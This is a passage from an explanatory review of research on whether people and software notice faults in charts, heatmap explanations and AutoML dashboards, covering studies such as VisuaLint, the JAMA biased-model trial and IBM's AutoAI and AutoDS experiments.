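Overlapping dots in a dot plot can hide how many points are in one place. If each dot has opacity *a*, then *k* dots in the same place cover 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* of the background. At an opacity of 0.7, two dots cover 91% and three cover 97%, so a pile of ten looks no different from a pile of three. At 0.0875, the faintest setting in the experiment, three dots cover 24% and ten cover 60%. Correll and colleagues had planned to include 0.7, the default in the charting tool Vega-Lite, but it turned the plots almost solid black in pilot tests, so they started at 0.35.

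These defaults matter for an AutoML dashboard because users have no reason to change the settings of a chart that looks normal. In 2018, the statistics language R and the web charting library D3 used Sturges' rule for histograms by default. R and Tableau, a dashboard program, drew fully opaque dots by default. Correll and colleagues advise against Sturges' rule for checking data. Another simple formula, the Freedman-Diaconis rule, would give 13 bars for data like theirs.

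Participants, however, found outliers most easily with the coarsest settings, mainly because heavy smoothing turns a clump of outliers into a wide, visible bump and blends stray extreme values into the main curve. A dashboard with one chart per column will therefore show some faults poorly whatever its settings. Correll and colleagues suggest combining a density curve with faint marks for the individual points, but they had not tested this.

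Some faults remain hidden at any level of smoothing because the chart shows only totals or averages. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) gives an example from a table of energy use by country. A line chart of the yearly totals drops sharply in 2012 because many countries have no figure for that year, but the drop looks like a cut in world consumption. The averages rise sharply instead, because the only countries left are members of the OECD, mostly rich countries that use more energy. A chart of the number of records per year would reveal the problem, but the analyst would have to think of drawing it.

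### When nobody mentions a fault

People do much worse when they don't know what to look for. In *VisuaLint*, Hopkins, Correll and Satyanarayan (2020) showed 18 charts to 62 people. Three charts were sound, and the other 15 each had one of five construction errors, such as a missing legend or a vertical axis that did not start at zero. Participants said whether each chart was well constructed and, if not, described what was wrong. They correctly identified 11% of the errors.

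The researchers then showed them example charts with the errors marked. Some saw a written note, some saw the faulty part of the chart redrawn in a sketchy style, like a spell checker's wavy line, and some saw both. Afterwards, everyone judged 18 new, unmarked charts.

| Error | Identified before the examples | Identified after |
|---|---|---|
| Missing legend | 33% | 58% |
| Colours too similar | 25% | 46% |
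| Axis does not start at zero | 8% | 18% |
| Two axes with very different scales | 1% | 15% |
| Negative numbers shown as sizes | 0% | 13% |

Before seeing the marked examples, nobody called a sound chart faulty, which matches the pattern of Ana, who accepts almost everything. Afterward, people wrongly rejected only 3% of the sound charts, so most of the improvement came from better detection rather than greater suspicion. Part of it may have come from practice, since every group saw marked examples before judging the second set. At the start, people who described themselves as very comfortable with charts identified 10% of the errors, about the same as the 9% identified by those who described themselves as very uncomfortable.

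These were errors in how the charts were drawn, not in the data, so the 11% can't be compared directly with the 49% in the lineup experiment. But it does suggest that people who aren't looking for a particular fault will accept most charts as they are.

People may also fail to draw the chart. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented table of the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one column against the other produces a picture of a gorilla waving. Some students were asked to test three hypotheses, for example that men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and to say what else they could conclude. The others were asked only what they concluded from the data. Among the 33 students in the analysis, the odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for those who were not given hypotheses (p = 0.034).

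The students with hypotheses could test them without a plot, and very often they never made one, so this result does not show that they failed to see something in plain view. The sample is also small, so the true effect could be much weaker or stronger.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) replied in the same journal with *The data-hypothesis relationship*. They argue that nobody explores data without some expectation of what might matter, and that missing an irrelevant gorilla is not like missing a scientific discovery. They also call the experiment a form of misdirection, like a magician's. They compare it to a study in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They say the radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for anything unusual.

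Yanai and Lercher reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that they were deliberately testing whether hypotheses distract people, and that the gorilla was only there to show who had plotted the data. Felin and colleagues responded again in *Data bias* (2021), arguing that data become meaningful only in response to a question.

The two sides disagree about how science makes discoveries, but both hold that the question people start with affects what they find. AutoML users usually start by asking how accurate the model is. A dashboard that plots the data automatically would have helped the students who never made a plot. It might not help users who, like the radiologists, have the picture in front of them but are looking for something else.

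For *Data Guards*, Sultanum, Bromley and Correll (2024) interviewed eight people who make dashboards and ten who rely on them at work. Users tended to notice a problem only when a figure differed from what they expected. Knowing what to expect takes experience, so novices are less likely to notice problems. One user who could not inspect the underlying data said, "I do trust the data because I don't have a choice."

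### When people do better than statistical procedures

Analysts can also use the lineup method to check whether a pattern in their own chart is more than chance. The usual example is a plot of residuals, which are the differences between the actual values and the values a model predicted. If a regression model fits well, its residuals scatter evenly around zero. A curve in the plot suggests that the model has missed a curved relationship in the data, and a fan shape suggests that its errors are larger for some predictions than for others.

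In a lineup, the analyst hides the real residual plot among 19 plots simulated from a model that fits. If observers who have not seen the real plot can pick it out, it probably contains a real pattern. In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 observers picked the real plot, while about four would be expected to pick it by guessing (p = 0.017).

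*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared such judgments with standard statistical tests. In the study, 443 people made 7,974 judgments of lineups in which the real plot had a known fault. In the main comparison, 11 people judged each lineup, and the researchers combined their choices into one verdict. Among models with a missed bend, the statistical test for curves rejected 69% and the observers rejected 32%. Among models with uneven errors, the test for that fault rejected 76% and the observers rejected 56%. The statistical tests also rejected all but one of the models that the observers rejected.

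The tests have the higher detection rate on these figures, but Li and colleagues favour the plots because the tests also reject models for departures too small to matter. They judge that a bend becomes a problem at about 3 to 3.5 on their severity scale. The test starts rejecting models at around 2, and the observers at around 3.25. But the researchers set that threshold by looking at example plots, which favours the observers. A fairer comparison would measure how much each departure distorts the model's predictions.

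A stronger argument for plots is that observers do not need to know the pattern in advance. At its usual setting, the test for curves became much weaker when the curve had many turning points. A higher setting made it stronger whatever the shape, and the researchers recommend it. But each test is built for one kind of fault and tends to miss others unless they are very strong, whereas observers can pick out a curve or a fan shape in the same lineup. Lineups also protect against false alarms. Li and colleagues mention a published study in which researchers saw separate groups of genes in a plot although the groups did not differ.

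The method requires a way to simulate fault-free data. The regression model provides one for residuals, but nobody knows exactly what a fault-free column of patients' ages should look like.

People can also do better than a statistical procedure when a small sample is misleading. Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024), in *Trust Your Gut*, asked 222 people about relationships such as the one between time on social media and hours of sleep. Participants stated what they believed and how sure they were, saw a chart of 7, 15 or 30 data points, and then revised their answer. Two programs received the same data and applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. One started from the participant's stated belief and the other from no belief.

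The programs were more accurate overall, but not when the sample's correlation was far from the one to be expected from the true relationship:

| Sample correlation is off by | Compared with the program that had the person's belief | Compared with the program that had no belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Program 2.1 times closer to the truth | Program 3.8 times closer |
| 0.2 | About equal | Person 3.0 times closer |
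| 0.4 | Person 1.7 times closer | Person 4.0 times closer |

About 41% of samples were off by at least 0.2 and 14% by at least 0.4. People did better on these samples because they gave surprising data less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. This habit is harmful when the surprising data are correct, and the chart alone doesn't show whether they are. Participants were also overconfident, and their answers varied more than those of either program.

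Koonchanok and colleagues defined the truth as the average beliefs of 61 other online workers and generated the data to match, which probably helped the participants because common opinion was correct by design. An overseer who knows the subject well may have a similar advantage when a faulty table produces an implausible relationship, but one whose expectations are wrong would reject good data because it seemed implausible.

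### Automated plot reading

If people miss faults in charts, software could look for them first. Correll and colleagues propose warnings about anomalies that a particular chart shows badly, such as a gap in a histogram. McNutt and colleagues built a prototype that makes small changes to the data or the design and redraws the chart. It warns if a trivial change alters the chart a lot, or if a serious change leaves it looking the same.

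Software can also replace the observers in a lineup. *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores the strength of the pattern in a residual plot. An earlier paper, *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024), explains how the researchers trained the program's image model on 80,000 simulated plots with known departures. The program compares the real plot's score with the scores of 100 plots simulated from a model that fits. For a regression of cars' stopping distances on their speed, the real plot scored 3.16 and the simulated plots averaged 1.27. About 4% of the simulated plots scored as high as the real one, so the program reports a probable fault.

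In another example, the residuals seem to fan out, but only because there are fewer points on one side, and the program correctly raises no alarm. It flags a plot in which someone has hidden a line of text among the residuals. The standard test for curves misses the text, although two other tests catch it. These results apply to residual plots, not to data faults in general. The program would probably miss a leaked column, since it makes the residuals smaller without giving them a pattern.

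Language models can read many more kinds of chart, but they have shared some human weaknesses. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly reversed the horsepower column in a well-known table of cars, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Posit, the data software company that published the work, assembled 11 such cases. Models that plotted the altered data tended to describe the expected relationship rather than the plotted one. Posit found in a follow-up that passing on a second model's description of the plot did not solve the problem, because the main model mostly ignored the description when it conflicted with its own reading. *Your AI can't see gorillas* reports that two older models, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also missed Yanai and Lercher's gorilla.

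*Losing the Plot* (2025) reports that versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude read clean charts well but became much less accurate, and sometimes invented values, when parts of the chart were damaged or covered. If the fault is in the chart's design, models can look for it in the chart's code instead of the image. *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (2026) tested whether models could find design errors like those in the VisuaLint study in the code for 2,000 charts. Gemma 3 and GPT-oss, two models with downloadable weights, did well, while small Llama models often failed to answer in the required format.

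In a July newsletter, Posit (2026) reported that newer models were much better at reading surprising plots than those of the previous year, although they still fell short on a new version of the test. In a separate test using a table of data, the models mostly failed to notice that the cholesterol values from one study site were estimates filled in for missing measurements.

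## Heatmaps and clinicians working with biased models

Summary plots suit tables, where each column has its own meaning. A model that reads X-rays works from thousands of pixels, and a histogram of one pixel's brightness would be useless to a doctor. The usual chart for such a model is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image said to have driven the prediction. If the heatmap highlights the wrong region, the viewer is supposed to notice and stop relying on the prediction.

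### How Grad-CAM colours an image

Grad-CAM is a widely used way to make heatmaps, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of filters. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each one is a small grid of numbers, 14 by 14 in the networks they describe, and the numbers are high where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The method has five steps:

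1. Pick a class, such as pneumonia, and take the model's score for it.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each map. This average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

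In symbols, if A(k) is feature map number k and w(k) is its weight,

heatmap = max(0, w(1) × A(1) + w(2) × A(2) + …)

This invented example uses two feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to cloudy lung tissue and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to the edges of bones and has a weight of −0.25.

| Part of the X-ray | Cloudy lung | Bone edges | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
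| Top left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The colour falls on the top right, where the lung is cloudy. If the two weights were swapped, the top right would drop to zero, both cells on the left would rise to 1, and the colour would move to the bones. A doctor who saw that should conclude that the model is not using the lungs to diagnose pneumonia.

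A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a coarse patch of colour over a cat does not explain why the model's answer was "tiger cat" in particular. The heatmap is also approximate. To test its accuracy, they covered patches of each image and measured how much the model's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM heatmap was 0.25, where 1 would mean that both ranked the patches in the same order. For guided backpropagation, an older method, the correlation was 0.17.

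### Two early successes

Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps to find bias in a model they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine but scored only 82% in a later test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the model had learned to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained model scored 90% on a more balanced test.

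Heatmaps helped people find and fix this real fault. But those people had invented the method and were checking their own model, which had already done worse than expected.

The researchers also asked 54 online workers to compare heatmaps from two models of different accuracy. Both models had classified every picture correctly, so the workers could judge them only by the heatmaps. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that the better model was clearly more reliable, the average rating was 1.27 with a sharper version of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Heatmaps can therefore help lay people compare two models side by side, but an overseer usually has one model and has to decide whether it is good enough.

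### The hospital experiment

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA. The result mattered to regulators because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

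The study covers 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, with a median age of 34. In an online survey, each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether the causes included pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), and could choose more than one.

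Clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI. For the next six, a model gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. Three of the six had predictions from a sound model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. For the ninth patient, clinicians received advice from a fictional colleague.

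According to the trial's registration, copied on the website Syfrah, each biased model followed a crude rule. One always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient had a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD if a certain filter had been applied to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the sound model. Nobody told the clinicians which kind of model they were seeing.

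Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps, which appeared whenever a score was above 50. In one example from the University of Michigan, the sound model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia covers part of the lung. The biased model's heatmap for another patient marks the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a sign of age. That patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

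| What the clinician saw | Correct diagnoses | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Out of every 100 judgments, the biased model caused about 11 extra mistakes and the heatmaps prevented about two of them. The estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps might have made accuracy slightly worse or recovered almost two thirds of the loss. This is good evidence that heatmaps do not fully undo the harm, but weaker evidence that they have no effect, and a study several times larger might find a modest benefit. The extra 1.5 points that heatmaps seemed to add when the model was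 sound may also be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap heavily.

According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the biased models mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians diagnosed more diseases that patients did not have. Overreliance would have this effect, because the biased models diagnosed a disease in too many patients. Heatmaps did little to improve specificity.

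Jabbour told the magazine that the team had deliberately made the misplaced colour obvious and was surprised that clinicians did not react to it. The heatmap showed the problem, but a clinician still has to notice that the colour is on the bones, know that this means the model relied on them, and set the score aside and diagnose the patient unaided. Someone who doesn't know that AI models can be systematically biased has little reason to read a heatmap as a warning.

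The study has limits beyond its wide interval. Clinicians with a real patient might take more care than they would in an online survey, or they might have less time. They always saw the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons with the 73% baseline, although not the randomised comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps. The team registered the trial nine months after it ended, so the registration cannot show that they fixed their analysis in advance. They recorded the clinicians' diagnoses but did not ask whether the model was faulty, so the study gives no detection rate for biased models.

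### Deciding whether a model is ready to sell

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked people to judge the model itself. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some machine learning experience. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether the model was ready for customers.

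One model was sound, and another had been trained on photos in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs, so it could identify the breed from the background alone. The test photos had the same backgrounds, so most of this model's answers would have looked right, and the heatmaps were the main sign of trouble. In the other three cases, the fault was visible in the answers. The researchers had scrambled one model's training labels, reset the last layer of another to random values, and given the sound model breeds it had never seen.

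Participants firmly rejected the models that gave wrong answers, and mostly said the wrong answers were the reason. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Their average ratings depended on which of three methods had produced the heatmaps:

| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
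| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The first method colours each pixel by how much the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages that result over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image changes gradually from black to the real photo.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from heatmaps, and stress that some people still recommended the model that relied on backgrounds. The average ratings allow a more favourable reading of two methods, Gradient and SmoothGrad. People who saw these heatmaps rated the sound model 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than the faulty one, a large gap on a five-point scale. Most said their reason was that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. The odd backgrounds alone could have made people suspicious, and the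 study had no group without heatmaps to check this. But people who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps were shown similar photos and rated the faulty model no lower than the sound one, so the backgrounds alone probably don't explain the gap.

The choice of heatmap method therefore matters a great deal, and users will rarely know which one their software uses. In further tests without participants, some methods, including guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same heatmap after the researchers reset the upper layers of a network to random values. A sensible-looking heatmap from such a method is no evidence that the model works. Heatmaps were also poor at revealing wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers trained a model with 10% of its labels flipped, its heatmaps for the mislabelled pictures closely resembled those of a model trained with the right labels.

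### Cues that nobody suspects

The participants in the dog study could see the canyon and the highway, but many false cues are harder to spot. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations reveal a cue that the user has no reason to suspect. They trained models to estimate children's age group from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every image of a child in the group just before puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pair of stripes or a slight blur of the background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and images of dogs.

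To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to clean images from other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class that went with it. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. They then scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that coloured only the cue. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak match and 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one. For the hand X-rays the scores were:

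| Heatmap method | Faulty model, tag | Sound model, tag | Faulty model, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Both models' heatmaps marked the tag, the sound model's only somewhat less than the faulty model's, even though the sound model barely used it. With the dog photos the difference almost disappeared, and one method's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A viewer who rejected every model whose heatmap marked a tag would wrongly reject many sound ones. But the heatmaps hardly marked the blur, so even a viewer who suspected it would find little sign of it.

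The tag shows up only if the viewer happens to look at an image that has one and asks for the heatmap of the class associated with the tag. On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave heatmaps that only weakly matched those of a sound model (0.35 to 0.39). But someone using a single model has no sound model to compare it with and cannot tell which differences matter.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It offers a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation on that task. The score can show that an explanation contains a sign of the fault, but finding out whether people would notice that sign requires an experiment with people.

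### Does it help to know what to look for?

The natural defence of heatmaps is that they are tools for people who already have a suspicion, or who have learned to read them. Adebayo and colleagues tested the first half of this in 2022 with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The task was again to rate a dog classifier from 1 to 5. The researchers told one group about possible false cues and left the other group uninformed. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and some saw no explanation. Others saw a bar chart of how much the prediction depended on named concepts, such as floppy ears, from a method called TCAV, and others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The median ratings were:

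| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept chart | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heatmap. This is an improvement, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model rated 3 might well go into use. Telling participants about the cues did not change the median ratings for heatmaps. The researchers conclude that only the informed participants with concept charts rejected the faulty model.

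Even this success is open to doubt. Among people with concept charts, the warning lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the sound model's from 4 to 3. The gap stayed at one point, so the warning may only have made people more suspicious in general, like the reviewer Carla in the earlier example. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did. Concept charts also depend on what the user already suspects, because someone has to think of hospital tags, collect pictures of them and ask the software to test that concept.

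The evidence on training is thinner. Experience with machine learning did not make the testers in the 2020 study reliable, and medical experience did not protect the clinicians in the JAMA study. Neither group had both kinds of knowledge, and neither experiment compared people who had practised reading heatmaps with people who had not. The JAMA researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better than those who took part. Radiologists, who read X-rays all day, are obvious candidates. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a review, says that heatmaps sometimes help radiologists detect obvious failures, but that convincing heatmaps can also make them trust wrong predictions more. It calls for training in reading heatmaps critically.

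Training might help. In the VisuaLint study described earlier, people who saw a few marked examples became much better at finding badly drawn charts and were hardly more likely to reject good ones. Similar examples of misplaced colour might have helped the clinicians who overlooked the bones. Such examples would not help with the blur, because the heatmaps barely mark it.

Other kinds of visual explanation may suit clinicians better. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus from images and explains its estimate using prototypes, typical examples it has learned. They measured trust, reliance and performance separately, including whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately, and the paper's subtitle refers to variation between clinicians on all three. Group averages, like those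 in the JAMA study, can hide the fact that an explanation helps some clinicians and misleads others.

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test for it more directly than with a heatmap. If the cue is a hospital tag, they can paste the tag onto clean images and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their models. The biased pneumonia model would have been just as easy to expose. It gave every patient aged 80 or older a high score, so a confusion matrix for that age group alone would have shown that it flagged all the healthy lungs as well as the infected ones. Jabbour also recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians.

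## Extra charts and willingness to deploy in the IBM AutoAI study

The hospital experiment measured whether heatmaps kept clinicians from making mistakes. AutoML researchers have more often asked whether charts make people trust the system. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) asked this about AutoAI, IBM's commercial AutoML product. The team, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, ran three linked studies: interviews about what people want to know before they trust such a system, an experiment with charts, and a card-sorting task in which people ranked kinds of information.

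### Twenty students and a loan model

The experiment had 20 participants, all students with some experience of machine learning. They worked with printed screens from AutoAI, which had produced four pipelines for deciding whether to approve loans. The basic packet contained performance metrics, an ROC curve, a precision-recall curve, a confusion matrix and a chart of the most important inputs. A fuller packet added charts of how each input's values were distributed for some students, and for others a diagram of feature engineering, the step in which the software builds new inputs from the original columns.

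Each student judged both a basic and a fuller packet. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.2 with the basic packet and 4.1 with the fuller one. The number of students willing to deploy one of the models rose from 3 of 20 (15%) to 16 (80%). At least 13 students must have changed from no to yes, which is far too many to explain by chance, even in such a small group.

The size of the change is less certain than its direction. *Should a machine be trusted?* (Jenytin, 2021), a master's thesis that followed up the experiment, points out that the students had nothing to lose by trusting the system. They could also see that one packet was an expanded version of the other, and some may have guessed which one the researchers wanted them to prefer.

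The models were almost certainly the same in both packets. All four pipelines came from a single run of AutoAI, and the fuller packet was the basic one with extra pages, although Drozdal and colleagues do not say outright that the models were identical. The students became much more willing to use models that had not changed. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the models were fit for use:

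| If the models were | Mistakes with the basic packet | Mistakes with the fuller packet |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17 of 20 rejected a sound model | 4 of 20 rejected a sound model |
| Faulty | 3 of 20 accepted a faulty model | 16 of 20 accepted a faulty model |

In the first case the extra charts corrected 13 mistakes, and in the second they caused 13. The experiment included no analysis that the researchers knew to be faulty, so its results fit both cases equally well and can't show whether the change in trust was in the right direction.

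The added pages could have helped someone find a fault. A chart of applicants' incomes might show a spike of filled-in values, and a feature engineering diagram might show the software combining two columns nonsensically. A student who looked for such problems and found none would have had a good reason to trust the models more, but would have given the same answers as a student who was just impressed by the extra detail. To tell these students apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a faulty pipeline in half of the packets and check whether willingness to deploy rose less for those.

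The basic packet contained nearly everything on a typical AutoML results page, yet 17 of 20 students would not act on it. The ROC curves and confusion matrices evidently did not persuade them. Some reluctance was reasonable, because those charts don't reveal data leakage.

### The card that ranked 24th

In the card-sorting study, participants ranked 27 kinds of information by how important each was for trusting an AutoML system. Performance metrics came first and charts of performance second. Information about how the data was split for training and testing came 24th.

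How the data is split into training and test rows determines what the metrics mean. Suppose a model is right about 70% of new loan applicants, but 30% of the test rows are copies of training rows, which the model has memorised and always gets right. Its measured accuracy would be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. The top-ranked card would show 79%, and every performance chart would be consistent with that figure because they all use the same test rows. Readers would need a description of the split to discover that the figure overstates the model's accuracy on new applicants by nine percentage points.

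Users of AutoAI have some control over this. According to IBM's *Configuring a classification or regression experiment*, a help page from February 2025, the software tests the model on a random sample of rows, or on the newest rows if the user specifies that the data is in order. For loans the difference can be large. If interest rates jumped in one year, a random split puts some of that year's loans in both the training and test data, so the model is tested on conditions it has already seen, while a bank using the model has to predict next year's loans. The same page describes an option to skip duplicate rows in the training data, but presents it as a way to speed up training.

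People may sensibly rank the split low because they assume that an automated system always holds back some data for testing, and software does this more reliably than people. But someone still has to specify that two rows describe the same borrower under different account numbers, or that the order of the rows matters. A reviewer who knows the data is most likely to notice if the split ignores these facts, but would need to see the split to do so.

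The ranking records only what people said they wanted, so they might still have paid attention to the split if a dashboard had shown it. But the ranking is a poor guide for designers, because a dashboard that followed it would give the most space to figures that an error in the split would inflate and the least to information that could expose the error.

### Better models, less confidence

A second experiment from IBM found that people trusted automated models too little. In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) recruited 30 professional data scientists from a multinational technology company and gave them 30 minutes to build the best model they could. The model had to predict heart disease from 13 inputs, using data on 303 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to use AutoDS, a prototype AutoML system. The other 15 wrote Python code in a notebook, starting with some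 ready-made code and a list of suggested algorithms.

AutoDS showed a tree diagram of the pipelines it was trying and a table that ranked the finished models. Users could open a model to see its confusion matrix, other metrics and a chart of important inputs, or to download the code that produced the model.

| | Notebook | AutoDS |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished without an error | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
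| Average AUC, error-free results only | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Time to first results | 15.0 minutes for one model | 4.3 minutes for eight models |
| Confidence in the chosen model, 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The automated models were better on average, but people were less confident in them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who wrote their own code believed in their models more because they had put more effort into them. AutoDS users also questioned choices the system had made for them. One was unsure about the new inputs it had created, and another wondered why it had chosen different algorithms in different cases.

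The errors matter more for oversight than the difference in AUC. Some people in the notebook group forgot to split the data and reported a very high score on the same patients they had trained the model on. Others reported the wrong metric. The group's confidence rating apparently includes these people, so the more confident group was the one in which seven of the 15 people had made mistakes. The averages do not show whether those seven were as confident as the other eight.

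The advantage in AUC is less certain. The comparison leaves out nearly half of the notebook group, and everyone used the same 303 patients. If the test set were a fifth of those patients, a single AUC of 0.92 would be uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, several times the difference between the groups. Low confidence was also reasonable, because the question asked how confident people would be if they had to deploy the model, and few hospitals should deploy a model built from 303 records in half an hour.

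Confidence in a particular model and trust in automation moved in opposite directions. AutoDS users rated their trust in automated data science tools in general at 2.7 out of 5 before the session and 3.5 after it, and all 15 said they wanted to use AutoDS in their daily work. Asking only about the tool or only about the model would have missed this difference.

The AutoDS users spent about ten minutes on average with the ranked table and the tree diagram, and seven of the 15 opened the generated code and edited it. Two of the seven improved the score, two made it slightly worse and three gave up their changes. Some edited the code just to see whether the score would change as they expected, and were reassured when it did. This tests whether the code does what it appears to do, but a pipeline with a leaked column would pass. Wang and colleagues also report that people who inspected more pipelines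 ended up with better models. That result deserves little weight because it comes from a regression that fits 11 factors to 15 people.

### Should transparency raise trust?

Drozdal and colleagues assume that making an AutoML system more transparent should increase trust in it. The AutoDS result gives this some support, since people who doubt good models won't make good use of them. Wang and colleagues also want AutoML systems to explain their decisions better, for example by showing which candidates they rejected and why, but warn that showing everything would overwhelm users.

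The case for raising trust is strongest when most models are sound. Suppose 90 of every 100 automated models are sound and 10 are faulty, and people accept the same share of both. If a fuller dashboard raises that share from 15% to 80%, as in the loan experiment, the number of correct decisions (accepting a sound model or rejecting a faulty one) rises from 22 to 74 out of 100. But the number of faulty models in use also rises, from 1.5 to 8. One in ten accepted models is still faulty, because people are no better at telling sound models from faulty ones. The extra faulty models may be acceptable if they recommend films, but not if they diagnose sepsis.

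The objection is that the goal should be calibrated trust rather than more trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) similarly distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their meta-analysis of 90 studies found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. A jump as large as the one in the loan experiment is unusual.

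Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) had already shown in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can raise trust in a model that people would reject if they knew how it worked. They built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which law students had said such a model must not use, and ignored previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court, which the students considered most relevant. They also asked 41 of these students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations.

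| What the student saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
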